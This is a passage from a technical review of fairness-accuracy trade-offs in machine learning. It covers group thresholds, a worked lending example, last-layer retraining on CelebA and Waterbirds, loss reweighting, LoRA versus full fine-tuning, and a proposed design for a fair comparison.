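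The result also holds approximately for imperfect scores. Let $d$ be the largest difference, across all cut-offs, groups and outcomes, between the share of people with a real score above the cut-off and the share with an ideal score above it. The best equalised odds predictor built from the real score has an error rate at most $2\sqrt2\,d$ above the optimum. With $d=0.05$, the error rate could be about 14 percentage points above the optimum, so the guarantee is weak unless the score is very good.

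### An example with four types of applicant

Suppose the lender's data divide applicants into four types. Half of all applicants are men and half are women, and men and women of the same type are equally likely to repay.

| Type | Probability of repaying | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

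With no constraint, the best rule accepts types 1 and 2. Its accuracy for men is

$$0.4\times0.9+0.3\times0.6+0.2\times0.6+0.1\times0.9=0.75$$

and it is also 0.75 for women. The rule accepts 70% of men and 30% of women, a parity gap of 0.4.

Exact parity needs $\lambda=0.1$, which puts the thresholds at 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. One optimal rule accepts half of each sex. Among men, it accepts all of type 1 and a random third of type 2. Among women, it accepts types 1 and 2 and a random two thirds of type 3. This rule changes the unconstrained decision for 20% of men and 20% of women, and the chance that each of those decisions is right falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Accuracy therefore falls by $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, to 0.71. Without randomisation, the only thresholds with exact parity accept everyone or no one, with an accuracy of 0.5.

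Now suppose a frozen encoder merges types 1 and 2 into "high" and types 3 and 4 into "low". The unconstrained rule makes the same decisions as before, so its accuracy is still 0.75. But parity has become more expensive. The share of "high" men who repay is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.9+0.3\times0.6}{0.7}=0.771$$

To accept only half of the men, the lender must reject some "high" men at random, many of whom are type 1. Each rejection lowers the chance of being right by $2\times0.771-1=0.543$. The same calculation also applies to women that the lender accepts from the "low" group. Accuracy therefore falls by $0.2\times0.543=0.109$, to 0.641.

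Enforcing parity lowers accuracy by four points with one encoder and eleven with the other, although both have the same accuracy before the constraint. No new head can recover the difference, because it cannot distinguish type 1 from type 2.

The merged scores are also calibrated. Of the men with a score of 0.771, 77.1% repay. The lender would not detect the problem with this encoder by checking accuracy or calibration, but would detect it by checking the mean squared error of the probabilities, which rises from 0.165 with four types to 0.186 with two.

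Sharma and colleagues' method estimates the best attainable trade-off curve from scores and group labels alone. If the scores came from the merged encoder, the estimate at exact parity would be 0.64, which is the limit for that encoder and not for the data. On the Adult census data, their estimated curve was better than those of all the fairness algorithms they compared, even when the scores came from a simple logistic regression.

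### When thresholds fail completely

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) uses a counterexample to show that correcting a finished model can leave it no better than chance. The data have one yes-or-no feature and a sensitive attribute, and half of the outcomes are positive. For example, the attribute might match the outcome 90% of the time and the feature 80% of the time, independently of each other once the outcome is known.

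The most accurate yes-or-no predictor repeats the attribute and ignores the feature. It is right 90% of the time, but it accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other. A later correction uses only this prediction and the attribute, which are identical, so it cannot distinguish qualified from unqualified people within a group. To satisfy equalised odds, it must ignore both, which reduces accuracy to 50%. Predicting from the feature alone would have satisfied equalised odds with 80% accuracy.

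This is consistent with the result of Hardt and colleagues because the finished model outputs only yes or no. In this example, the true probability of a positive outcome is about 0.97 or 0.69 in one group and 0.31 or 0.03 in the other. Applying a threshold of 0.8 to the first group and 0.2 to the second reproduces the 80% predictor.

Woodworth and colleagues also give a version in which the model outputs a score and is trained on squared error, but may use only one input. Training selects the protected attribute as that input, and applying fair thresholds to the score again does no better than chance. This version is closer to the case of a frozen encoder, which may have kept the most predictive information and dropped something slightly less predictive that a fair predictor would need.

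They conclude that fairness has to be part of training, and propose training with a fairness constraint on half the data and then correcting the predictions on the other half. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) later tested a similar combination and reports that adding a correction to models trained for fairness usually gave results between those of the two methods used separately, rather than better than both.

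### Thresholds against other methods on tabular data

Experiments can test whether such failures happen with real data. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five from the US census and one from a survey of medical spending. They also varied the number of groups, for a total of 11 test scenarios. In each scenario, they trained 50 models with each of 20 methods, including ordinary training, training with fairness constraints, and altering the data before training.

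Earlier comparisons between group thresholds and other fairness methods were unreliable for two reasons. Researchers often applied thresholds to a weaker model than the one their own method produced, and they required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods some remaining gap. To address the first problem, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each model by choosing the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy with no fairness constraint. They then took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data and found its best thresholds for each permitted equalised odds gap.

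On the test data, this one model with different thresholds matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The fair representation method of Zemel and colleagues, one of the competitors, could reach small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy.

Fairness training may still be useful despite this result. On three of the five census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate model, and its fairness constraint or altered data seem to have led to better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation these methods use may be one reason. The best models all used gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, so the study did not test frozen neural encoders. It also did not cover images or text. Cruz and Hardt think thresholds work well on tabular data because scores on such data are probably already close to the true probabilities.

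*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a contrary result from comparing a fairness penalty with the thresholds of Hardt and colleagues on Adult. Both had an equalised odds gap of about two points, but accuracy was 83.3% with the penalty and 80.3% with thresholds. AUC was also higher with the penalty, 90.2 against 84.4, so the two methods may not have started from equally good scores, a problem that unprocessing was meant to correct.

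Thresholds can also overfit. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a standard threshold tool to models for lending, criminal justice, health and other areas. The tool improved fairness in nine of the 14 cases where the original parity gap was above 0.2, but worsened it in three of the four where the gap was below 0.05. All five failures among the large-gap cases disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on held-out data.

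### The loss that no choice of weights can avoid

Part of the cost of parity has nothing to do with freezing. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on error that applies to every encoder and every head. Let $b_m$ and $b_w$ be the base rates, the true shares of men and women with a positive label, and let $e_m$ and $e_w$ be the error rates. Under exact parity, the model accepts the same share $r$ of both sexes. If 63% of men are qualified and the model accepts 50%, it must be wrong about at least 13% of men. In general $e_m\ge|b_m-r|$ and $e_w\ge|b_w-r|$, so

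$$e_m+e_w\;\ge\;|b_m-r|+|r-b_w|\;\ge\;|b_m-b_w|$$

If the model has a remaining parity gap, the same argument gives a limit of $|b_m-b_w|$ minus that gap.

In the lending example, the base rates are 0.63 and 0.37, so under parity the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.26. They add up to 0.58 with all four types and 0.72 with the merged types, both well above the minimum. A lender who knew exactly who would repay could reach the minimum by accepting half of each sex, wrongly rejecting 13% of men and wrongly accepting 13% of women, for an accuracy of 87%. The limits of the lender's data reduce accuracy from 87% to 71%, and the encoder reduces it further to 64%.

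For hair colour in the CelebA test set, the base rates for men and women differ by 0.179. A model with exact demographic parity makes the fewest errors when they all fall on men, the smaller group, and even then its accuracy cannot exceed 93.1%. The ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained was 94.8% accurate. Equalised odds has no such limit, because a perfect predictor satisfies it.

### How far real representations are from the best trade-off

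The optimum is known in the lending example, but researchers have to estimate it for photographs. In *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) estimated the best trade-off for a predictor given the photograph, and for an ideal predictor given the true label and group, which is limited only by the relation between labels and groups. On the CelebA and census tasks they tested, the two curves for equalised odds were about 20 points of accuracy apart when little fairness was required and about 40 points apart when a lot was, a gap that only better input data could close.

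The table compares the curve for photographs with methods that train the representation for fairness. The task was to predict sex from the photographs in FairFace, with seven racial groups. Each cell gives accuracy and then the gap, both in percentage points. The equalised odds gap here is the average of the two differences in error rates.

| Method | Equal true-positive rates | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
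|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | 93.4 / 1.3 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 92.5 / 6.1 |
| FairHSIC | 91.0 / 1.3 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 91.4 / 5.9 |
| OptNet-ARL | 92.9 / 1.7 | 93.4 / 2.3 | 93.3 / 5.8 |
| Estimated best | 96.2 / 0.3 | 97.9 / 1.1 | 94.4 / 3.1 |

All three methods were less accurate and less fair than the estimated best, so allowing a method to change the encoder is not enough to reach the optimum. K-T<sub>Opt</sub>, which transforms features that another network has already computed, came closest to the curve for demographic parity on CelebA and the census data. This is some evidence that a fixed representation can support a good trade-off, although the method could not cover the whole range of fairness levels.

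Dehdashtian and colleagues then evaluated more than 900 pretrained image models by fitting a logistic regression to each one's representation. On CelebA, the task was to recognise high cheekbones, and the groups combined sex and age. The best models were about as accurate as the curve allows, but they had equalised odds gaps above 11 points and parity gaps above 20. On FairFace, more accurate models tended to have smaller equalised odds gaps, and a few did better than the estimated curve, probably because they had trained on much more data.

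These distances are hard to interpret as the effect of freezing the representation. The logistic regressions had no fairness objective, so a large gap may come from the head rather than the representation. A better test would fit group thresholds or a fairness penalty to each frozen representation. The curve is also uncertain. The researchers fitted and measured it on the same photographs, which makes it look better than a model could do on new ones, and their method may not find the optimum.

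Sakata and Fukuchi come closer to that test. Their method, GFB, uses the same group thresholds as FairBayes, so an operator can also adjust its trade-off after training. Unlike FairBayes, GFB first trains the representation to work well with thresholds. The difference between the two is therefore an estimate of how much a fair predictor loses by using an ordinary representation.

In the comparison that also included FairBiNN, GFB clearly beat FairBayes on the photographs, but its lead was less certain on the tabular data. This fits Cruz and Hardt's results, since ordinary scores seem to be nearly good enough for tabular data but not for photographs. On every dataset, GFB also beat YOTO, a single network that takes the desired trade-off as an extra input.

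The theory behind GFB is less convincing than these results. Sakata and Fukuchi split a model's accuracy into its accuracy at exact parity and the amount it regains when the fairness requirement is relaxed. They argue that a representation gives a better trade-off if the second part is large, which happens when people's scores lie close to the thresholds for exact parity. But a representation can also regain more because exact parity lowered its accuracy more. In the lending example, removing the fairness requirement regains four points of accuracy with four types and eleven with merged types, yet the merged encoder is less accurate at every parity gap below 0.4. GFB also trains for accurate predictions, which probably keeps it from ending up with such an encoder.

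### When the predictor cannot use group membership

All the threshold rules described so far require each person's group at prediction time, which a lender may not know or may not be allowed to use. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists 16 methods for correcting finished models, and only five of them work without this information.

The best rule then has to guess. Accepting a person with features $x$ adds to the men's acceptance rate in proportion to the probability that this person is a man, and likewise for women. The threshold becomes

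$$\eta(x)>\frac12+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{P(m\mid x)}{p_m}-\frac{P(w\mid x)}{p_w}\right)$$

where $\eta(x)$ is now the probability of repaying given the features alone. If the group is known, one of the two probabilities is one and the other is zero, which gives back the earlier rule. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, show that the best fair prediction of a number, such as a salary, relies on the same kind of guess. A rule that may not treat men and women differently therefore does so indirectly. It may also favour or penalise people for features that are irrelevant to the outcome but typical of one sex.

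In the lending example, men make up 80% of type 1, 60% of type 2, 40% of type 3 and 20% of type 4. Exact parity needs $\lambda=\tfrac23$, which gives the four types thresholds of 0.9, 0.633, 0.367 and 0.1. One optimal rule accepts a random third of type 1, all of type 3 and nobody else. It accepts a third of each sex, but it rejects applicants who have a 60% chance of repaying and accepts others who have a 40% chance. Divol and Gaucher prove that the best fair prediction can reverse the order of people within a group in this way. Thresholds that depend on the group never reverse this order, though they may treat people with equal scores differently by chance.

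| What the predictor sees | No constraint | Parity, sex known | Parity, sex unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.517 |
| Merged types | 0.750 | 0.641 | 0.500 |

Losing access to sex lowers accuracy far more here than merging the types does. With merged types, a predictor can accept equal shares of men and women only by treating "high" and "low" applicants alike, which is no more accurate than guessing at random. Retraining the encoder could raise accuracy only from 0.500 to 0.517. An encoder trained to be independent of sex can also reach at most 0.517 if it sees only the applicant's type.

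These figures are for demographic parity, which reduces accuracy especially when the features that predict repayment also predict sex. Equalised odds can reduce accuracy less, because it permits different acceptance rates where the groups' true repayment rates differ. Mao and colleagues trained last layers for equalised odds without sex as an input, so those layers could reduce the gap only by reweighting the features in the frozen representation.

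## Whether the gains come from restricting the weights or from the data and tuning

Freezing the representation can lower, but never raise, the best accuracy a fair predictor could reach. Yet many studies found that training part of a network gave fairer results than training all of it. Most of those studies also changed something besides the number of trainable weights. The partial method often had balanced data, examples the encoder had not seen, or more careful tuning, any of which could have produced the gain.

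### The missing comparison on CelebA

In the main results of Mao and colleagues, every comparison between full and last-layer training also changes the data. They trained the full network on the 162,770 unbalanced training photographs, but retrained the last layer on either the 19,867 validation photographs, which the encoder had not seen, or the balanced set. The tuning may also have differed, since they report the chosen settings only for the last-layer methods.

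Their hair-only test comes closer to the missing comparison because it included a whole network trained on a balanced sample with no fairness penalty. On ordinary test photographs, that network's worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 26.8% after training on the unbalanced photographs. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data, also without a penalty, gave 73.2%. So balancing the data greatly helped the worst group even when every weight was trainable.

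The retrained last layer had higher average accuracy, 90.8% against 83.5%, although the first figure is a weighted accuracy and the second a plain mean. An advantage would make sense, because last-layer retraining lets the encoder learn from all the photographs before balancing discards most of them. A balanced sample of the training set can hold at most 5,548 photographs, since there are only 1,387 blond men.

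Mao and colleagues trained one part of the network at a time on balanced data with the max-min objective. Worst-group accuracy was 78.1% when they trained the last layer and 77.0% when they trained the largest block, which has about 8,000 times as many weights. They did not include a version in which they trained every weight.

### Why last-layer retraining helps

LaBonte and colleagues found that retraining the last layer could help the worst group even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. If that were right, retraining would have a benefit apart from balancing the data. Hill and colleagues tried to explain this puzzling result using Waterbirds and CelebA with a ResNet-50, and CivilComments and MultiNLI with BERT.

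Their initial explanation combined two known effects. The first is neural collapse, which can occur late in training and shrinks the representations of all training examples in a class towards the class average. The largest groups dominate that average, so the original head would suit them best. Held-out examples do not collapse in this way. The second effect is that a new head fitted to these examples by gradient descent slowly approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest space between the classes and, under some conditions, also has the best worst-group accuracy.

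To test for collapse, they measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ describes how much representations vary inside a class, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ describes how far apart the class averages are, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure approaches zero as the classes collapse. Storing the two matrices for a ResNet-50 would take 150 GiB of memory, so the researchers estimated the trace by averaging $z^\top Mz$ over random vectors $z$, where $M$ is the matrix product inside the trace.

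The measure did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on the training and held-out data were also similar. The margin was no better an explanation. The correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53, and the new head was still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. Margins may matter on CelebA, where the correlations were all near 0.5, but the researchers rejected the explanation overall.

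They then tested group balance directly. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant and the classes balanced. They also included the held-out examples in the ordinarily trained model's data. On Waterbirds, for instance, they compared ordinary training on all the data with ordinary training on 80% followed by last-layer retraining on the other 20%.

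Last-layer retraining gave clear gains only when its held-out data had better group balance than the original training data. It lowered worst-group accuracy when the balance was worse, and did not beat ordinary training when the balance was equal. The worst-group accuracies of the two methods rose and fell together as the ratios changed, with an average correlation of 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments. The average correlation was lower on MultiNLI (0.80) and CelebA (0.74), and one of the five CelebA correlations was only 0.35.

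The two methods' accuracies were also close when both used the same group ratio, and closest on CivilComments. This matters because a high correlation alone would not rule out a constant advantage for one method. The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds and CelebA when the experiments were repeated with Swin-Tiny, an attention-based image network.

The result also held with the datasets' usual group ratios. Without any balancing, last-layer retraining either did worse than ordinary training or came within one standard deviation of it. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size, ordinary training beat every version of last-layer retraining.

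### Balancing that nobody intended

This finding changes how we should interpret methods that seem to work without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by sampling the rarer class more often, in both the original training and the retraining. Hill and colleagues found that this damages ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments, so the retrained head was compared with a weak model.

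On Waterbirds, the earlier study drew its held-out data from the validation set, where half of the land birds appear on water, compared with only 5% in the training set. The researchers therefore improved the group balance without using any group labels.

Automatic feature reweighting also balances groups indirectly, because the examples it upweights come disproportionately from the minority groups. With its error parameter $\gamma$ set to zero, the method becomes ordinary class balancing. Hill and colleagues infer that the performance of deep feature reweighting, which balances the groups explicitly, is probably the upper limit for last-layer methods that lack group labels.

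Freezing the encoder still helps. On CelebA, full training with more weight on the rarer class gave very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes brought it back to the level of the best class-balanced full training. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the stability of fitting a linear head to a fixed representation. Partial training can therefore beat a badly trained full network because it is easier to optimise, but here it only matched a well-trained one.

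In three cases, last-layer retraining beat every fully trained model by at least one standard deviation. The researchers tried 16 combinations of balancing methods on each of four datasets, with three runs each, so a few such results could be due to chance. They suggest that the particular examples used for retraining may also have mattered.

Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set can give much of the benefit of balancing the full training data. But these experiments did not include a fairness penalty, so they don't show whether a penalty generalises better when fewer weights are trained.

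### How heavily to weight the rare class

Developers can also balance data by multiplying the loss on rare examples by a factor, usually the ratio of the class sizes. If a fifth of the examples are positive, each counts four times as much as a negative one. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that this factor is too small when the new last layer has few training examples per weight.

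Let $\pi_+$ be the rare class's share of the data, $\pi_-$ the common class's share, and $\delta=d/n$ the number of dimensions in the representation divided by the number of retraining examples. For a simple model with round, bell-shaped classes and a squared-error loss, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

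The second term disappears as $n$ grows. The formula holds only when $\delta<2\pi_+$. Beyond that limit, no weight makes the error rates equal, so if the rare class makes up 5% of the data, equalizing them requires more than ten examples per dimension.

One of the paper's examples has $\pi_+=0.2$, $\delta=0.2$ and class centres four standard deviations apart. The usual weight is 4 and the corrected one is 7. Solving the paper's equations for this case gives the following error rates.

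| Method | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Usual weight (4) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Corrected weight (7) | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discarding common examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In this example, the corrected weight lowers the rare class's error by only about 0.1 points compared with the usual weight and raises the common class's by 1.4, according to Stromberg and colleagues' own equations. The paper describes the corrected weight as much better, but nearly all of the extra equality comes from making the common class worse off.

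Discarding data does badly in this theory because it leaves fewer examples for the same number of weights. On CelebA, however, Hill and colleagues got better last-layer results by discarding examples to balance the groups than by weighting them. They used a different loss and stopped training after a fixed number of passes through the data, so the theory does not describe their experiment exactly.

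Stromberg and colleagues also tested the formula on photographs, retraining the last layer of a ResNet-34 to recognise straight hair in CelebA. Three directions captured 99% of the variation in the representation, so they used $d=3$ instead of the full dimension. With only 20 retraining photographs, the corrected weight gave a much lower error for the worse-off class than the usual weight. With 1,000 photographs, the two weights were almost the same, and neither was the best choice.

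Loss weights may also explain why partial training sometimes helps. In *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), Qiao, Wu and colleagues point out that a network large enough to fit every example tends to reach the same solution with or without loss weights. A small last layer cannot fit every example, so it has to favour those with more weight.

Their method uses this property to learn a weight for each example. It fits the last layer to the weighted examples, measures each group's loss on a small labelled set, and adjusts the example weights to help the groups with high losses. Because the last-layer problem has a single minimum, they can calculate how changing an example's weight would affect the trained last layer. Worst-group accuracy was on average one point higher than with the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels.

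Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that other forms of regularisation can also make loss weights effective. A fair comparison would need to use such regularisation when training the full network.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The studies above retrain a small head. LoRA changes weights throughout the model, and researchers have compared it more directly with full fine-tuning. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024), Ding, Liu and colleagues trained four models with each method on the same tasks. The image models were ViT-Base and the larger Swin-v2-Large, and the language models were the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 and Mistral.

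Neither version had a fairness objective. Ding, Liu and colleagues chose tasks that do not teach fairness because they wanted to know whether LoRA has side effects on groups in ordinary use. The image models predicted sex or age in UTKFace, with race as the sensitive attribute. The language models detected hate speech against groups defined by gender, race, religion or sexuality.

In the image experiments in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Vision Models*, Ding and Chen gave full fine-tuning and LoRA nearly equal tuning. They tried the same four learning rates for both methods, with six training lengths for full fine-tuning and five for LoRA. LoRA could train for up to 12 passes through the data and full fine-tuning for up to eight, because LoRA seemed to need longer. The two methods reached similar overall accuracy.

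LoRA was not consistently less fair than full fine-tuning. With ViT-Base, it was less accurate at predicting the ages of Black people and had a wider equalised odds gap for Asian people when predicting sex. Both differences disappeared with Swin-v2-Large. The researchers suggest that the quality of the original model matters, but the two models also differ in size and design. For hate speech about religion, the method that looked fairer varied with the language model.

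The two methods also had similar calibration errors, including in the groups with the largest errors. LoRA's probabilities were more often close to 0 or 1, a sign of overconfidence.

Another test measured privacy with a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a particular example was in the training data. Models may memorise unusual examples more readily, so such attacks could expose members of small groups more often. On UTKFace, Swin-v2-Large resisted the attack slightly better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. On hate speech, Llama-2 resisted it about equally well with either method, though LoRA protected some groups better.

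The number of weights in the LoRA correction made little difference. On UTKFace, neither accuracy nor the equalised odds gap changed much as the rank, which sets that number, rose to 768. In translation from Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, gender bias also stayed nearly constant once the rank was high enough for good translations. Models trained on stereotyped translations became biased with both methods, though Llama-2 was less biased with LoRA.

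Ding and colleagues found that some tests of language models can create false differences between fine-tuning methods. They asked models yes-or-no questions about the people who wrote 50,000 gender-neutral reviews. Llama-2 answered "yes" over 99% of the time after full fine-tuning and "no" 99% of the time after LoRA. The preference remained when they reversed the question, so the answers reflected a bias toward a word rather than toward a gender.

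### When fine-tuning is meant to remove bias

The result changes when the training data are meant to reduce the model's bias. In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) collected toxic or stereotyped completions from Llama-2 and OPT, a smaller language model, and trained the models on harmless replacements. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions, while low-rank LoRA left most of them. As the rank rose, LoRA's results came closer to those of full fine-tuning.

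They also trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews and other sentences while making one group increasingly rare in the training data. Accuracy was lower for the rare group than for the common one, and the gap was larger at low ranks.

These results fit with those of Ding and colleagues if LoRA mainly limits how much training changes a model. Such a limit matters little when the new task is unrelated to the model's original bias, but a lot when the aim is to remove that bias, as it was when Zhao and colleagues trained on balanced generated faces.

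Two features of the experiment may exaggerate LoRA's weakness. The classification models all trained for five passes through the data, whereas Ding and Chen's tuning accounted for LoRA needing more. In the toxicity test, Tulu, a language model, both wrote the harmless replacements and judged the results, so a model that imitated Tulu's style more closely might have received better marks.

Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, come closest to a matched test with a fairness objective. They added the same penalty to LoRA and to full fine-tuning:

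$$L+\lambda\sum_g\left(L_g-\bar L\right)^2$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $\bar L$ is the mean of those averages. The best $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 100 was searched for separately for each combination of model, dataset and method. In most experiments on three image datasets and three models, LoRA with the penalty matched or beat full fine-tuning with the penalty. Higher ranks did not consistently help.

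This suggests that a small update can be enough when the objective itself penalizes unequal performance. But Sukumaran and colleagues applied the penalty to the classes the model predicts, such as types of aircraft, not to groups of people. They generally kept the version with the highest accuracy, so the experiments do not compare the methods at each level of fairness. Each result is also an average over only three runs.

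Later work has not settled this question. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes the evidence on LoRA as mixed, with results that depend on the rank, the original model's biases and the fine-tuning data. Better controls can also change results on accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) notes that earlier reports of equal accuracy often used the same data to choose a model and score it. With separate data for each step, a shared training procedure and 10 to 20 runs, LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

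### How far tuning alone can go

Almost any fairness method can look good if it is tuned more carefully than the methods it is compared with. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* compares ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven image datasets. To address uneven tuning, it searches for the best settings of every method on every dataset, which took over 10,000 hours on A100 processors.

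The benchmark first chooses the ordinary model that comes closest to the best performance seen for each group. It then searches for versions of the other methods that help both groups or, if there are none, versions that help the worse-off group but harm the other. Most fairness methods did not clearly beat the well-tuned ordinary model. The optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights affected fairness more than the batch size did.

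The table compares deep feature reweighting (the last-layer method of Kirichenko and colleagues) with random augmentation, which randomly distorts training images and has no fairness objective. Each cell gives the score of the worse-off group, then the gap between groups, in percentage points. Groups depend only on the sensitive attribute, not on the label. Scores are accuracies, except on the two skin datasets, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick-17k, where they are AUCs.

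| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Random augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.8 / 6.8 | 83.8 / 6.7 | 83.9 / 6.8 |
| UTKFace | 91.8 / 2.3 | 91.6 / 2.6 | 92.2 / 2.3 |
| FairFace | 66.3 / 0.9 | 62.5 / 1.6 | 67.7 / 1.4 |
| Facet | 64.3 / 4.3 | 63.1 / 4.9 | 64.9 / 3.8 |
| HAM10000 | 84.7 / 4.1 | 82.5 / 5.3 | 84.7 / 5.0 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | 88.4 / 2.9 | 88.6 / 2.9 | 90.2 / 2.5 |
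| Waterbirds | 84.2 / 2.9 | 89.1 / 1.5 | 84.5 / 3.1 |

Retraining the last layer helped the worse-off group substantially only on Waterbirds, the one dataset that is not about people. The benchmark's creators warn that methods tested on such data may look better than they would on data with real differences between social groups. The lack of a substantial gain on CelebA does not contradict the large gains in recognising blond hair, because the task here was to recognise wavy hair, and in the blond-hair task one group is extremely rare.

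The validation results for last-layer retraining were also misleading. The selected versions helped both groups on all seven datasets when measured on validation data, but on only two when measured on test data. This may be because deep feature reweighting normally fits its head to the validation data.

The benchmark recommends data augmentation as a way to improve fairness without losing accuracy. Augmentation raised overall performance on all seven datasets, but it also widened the gap between groups on five of them, though only slightly in some cases.

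Some fairness objectives improved the measures they targeted. GapReg, which penalises gaps during training, raised the equalised odds score on CelebA from 81.9 to 93.9 (100 means no gap) and lowered accuracy by about one point. This weakens the claim that a large network trained with a fairness objective will be fair only on its training data.

### A fair test of partial training

A fair test would compare partial and full training under the same conditions. For the hair-colour task, researchers could do the following:

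- Start every version from the same network and use the same photographs for further training. The fully trained version should also receive the held-out and balanced photographs. Running each version with and without balancing, and with and without the fairness penalty, would separate the effects of the data and the objective.
- Use the same fairness objective throughout. Its strength and any loss weights may need different values for different numbers of trainable weights, so the researchers should tune them separately for each version.
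- Allow each version the same number of tuning trials, over ranges wide enough that the best setting is not at the edge. The search should include early stopping and the learning rate, and the researchers should choose settings on photographs that they use for neither training nor the final test.
- Vary the number of trainable weights from the last layer alone to the whole network. At each size in between, they should train several random selections as well as the chosen one, with a separate learning-rate search for each.
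- Compare the best accuracy at each level of fairness, by varying the strength of the penalty. If the law allows the model to use sex when it makes predictions, the comparison should include a separate probability cut-off for each sex.
- Repeat the training and rotate the test set. At an accuracy of 85%, a 95% interval of two points either way needs about 1,200 photographs of blond men. The standard test set has 180, but the whole of CelebA has 1,749.

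If the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is the same however many weights are trained, the published gains probably came from the data, the objective or the tuning. If training fewer weights still gives better results on new photographs, even compared with training the full network with early stopping, then the restriction itself helps. To support the claim that bias lies in particular weights, training the chosen weights would also have to work better than training random selections of the same size.
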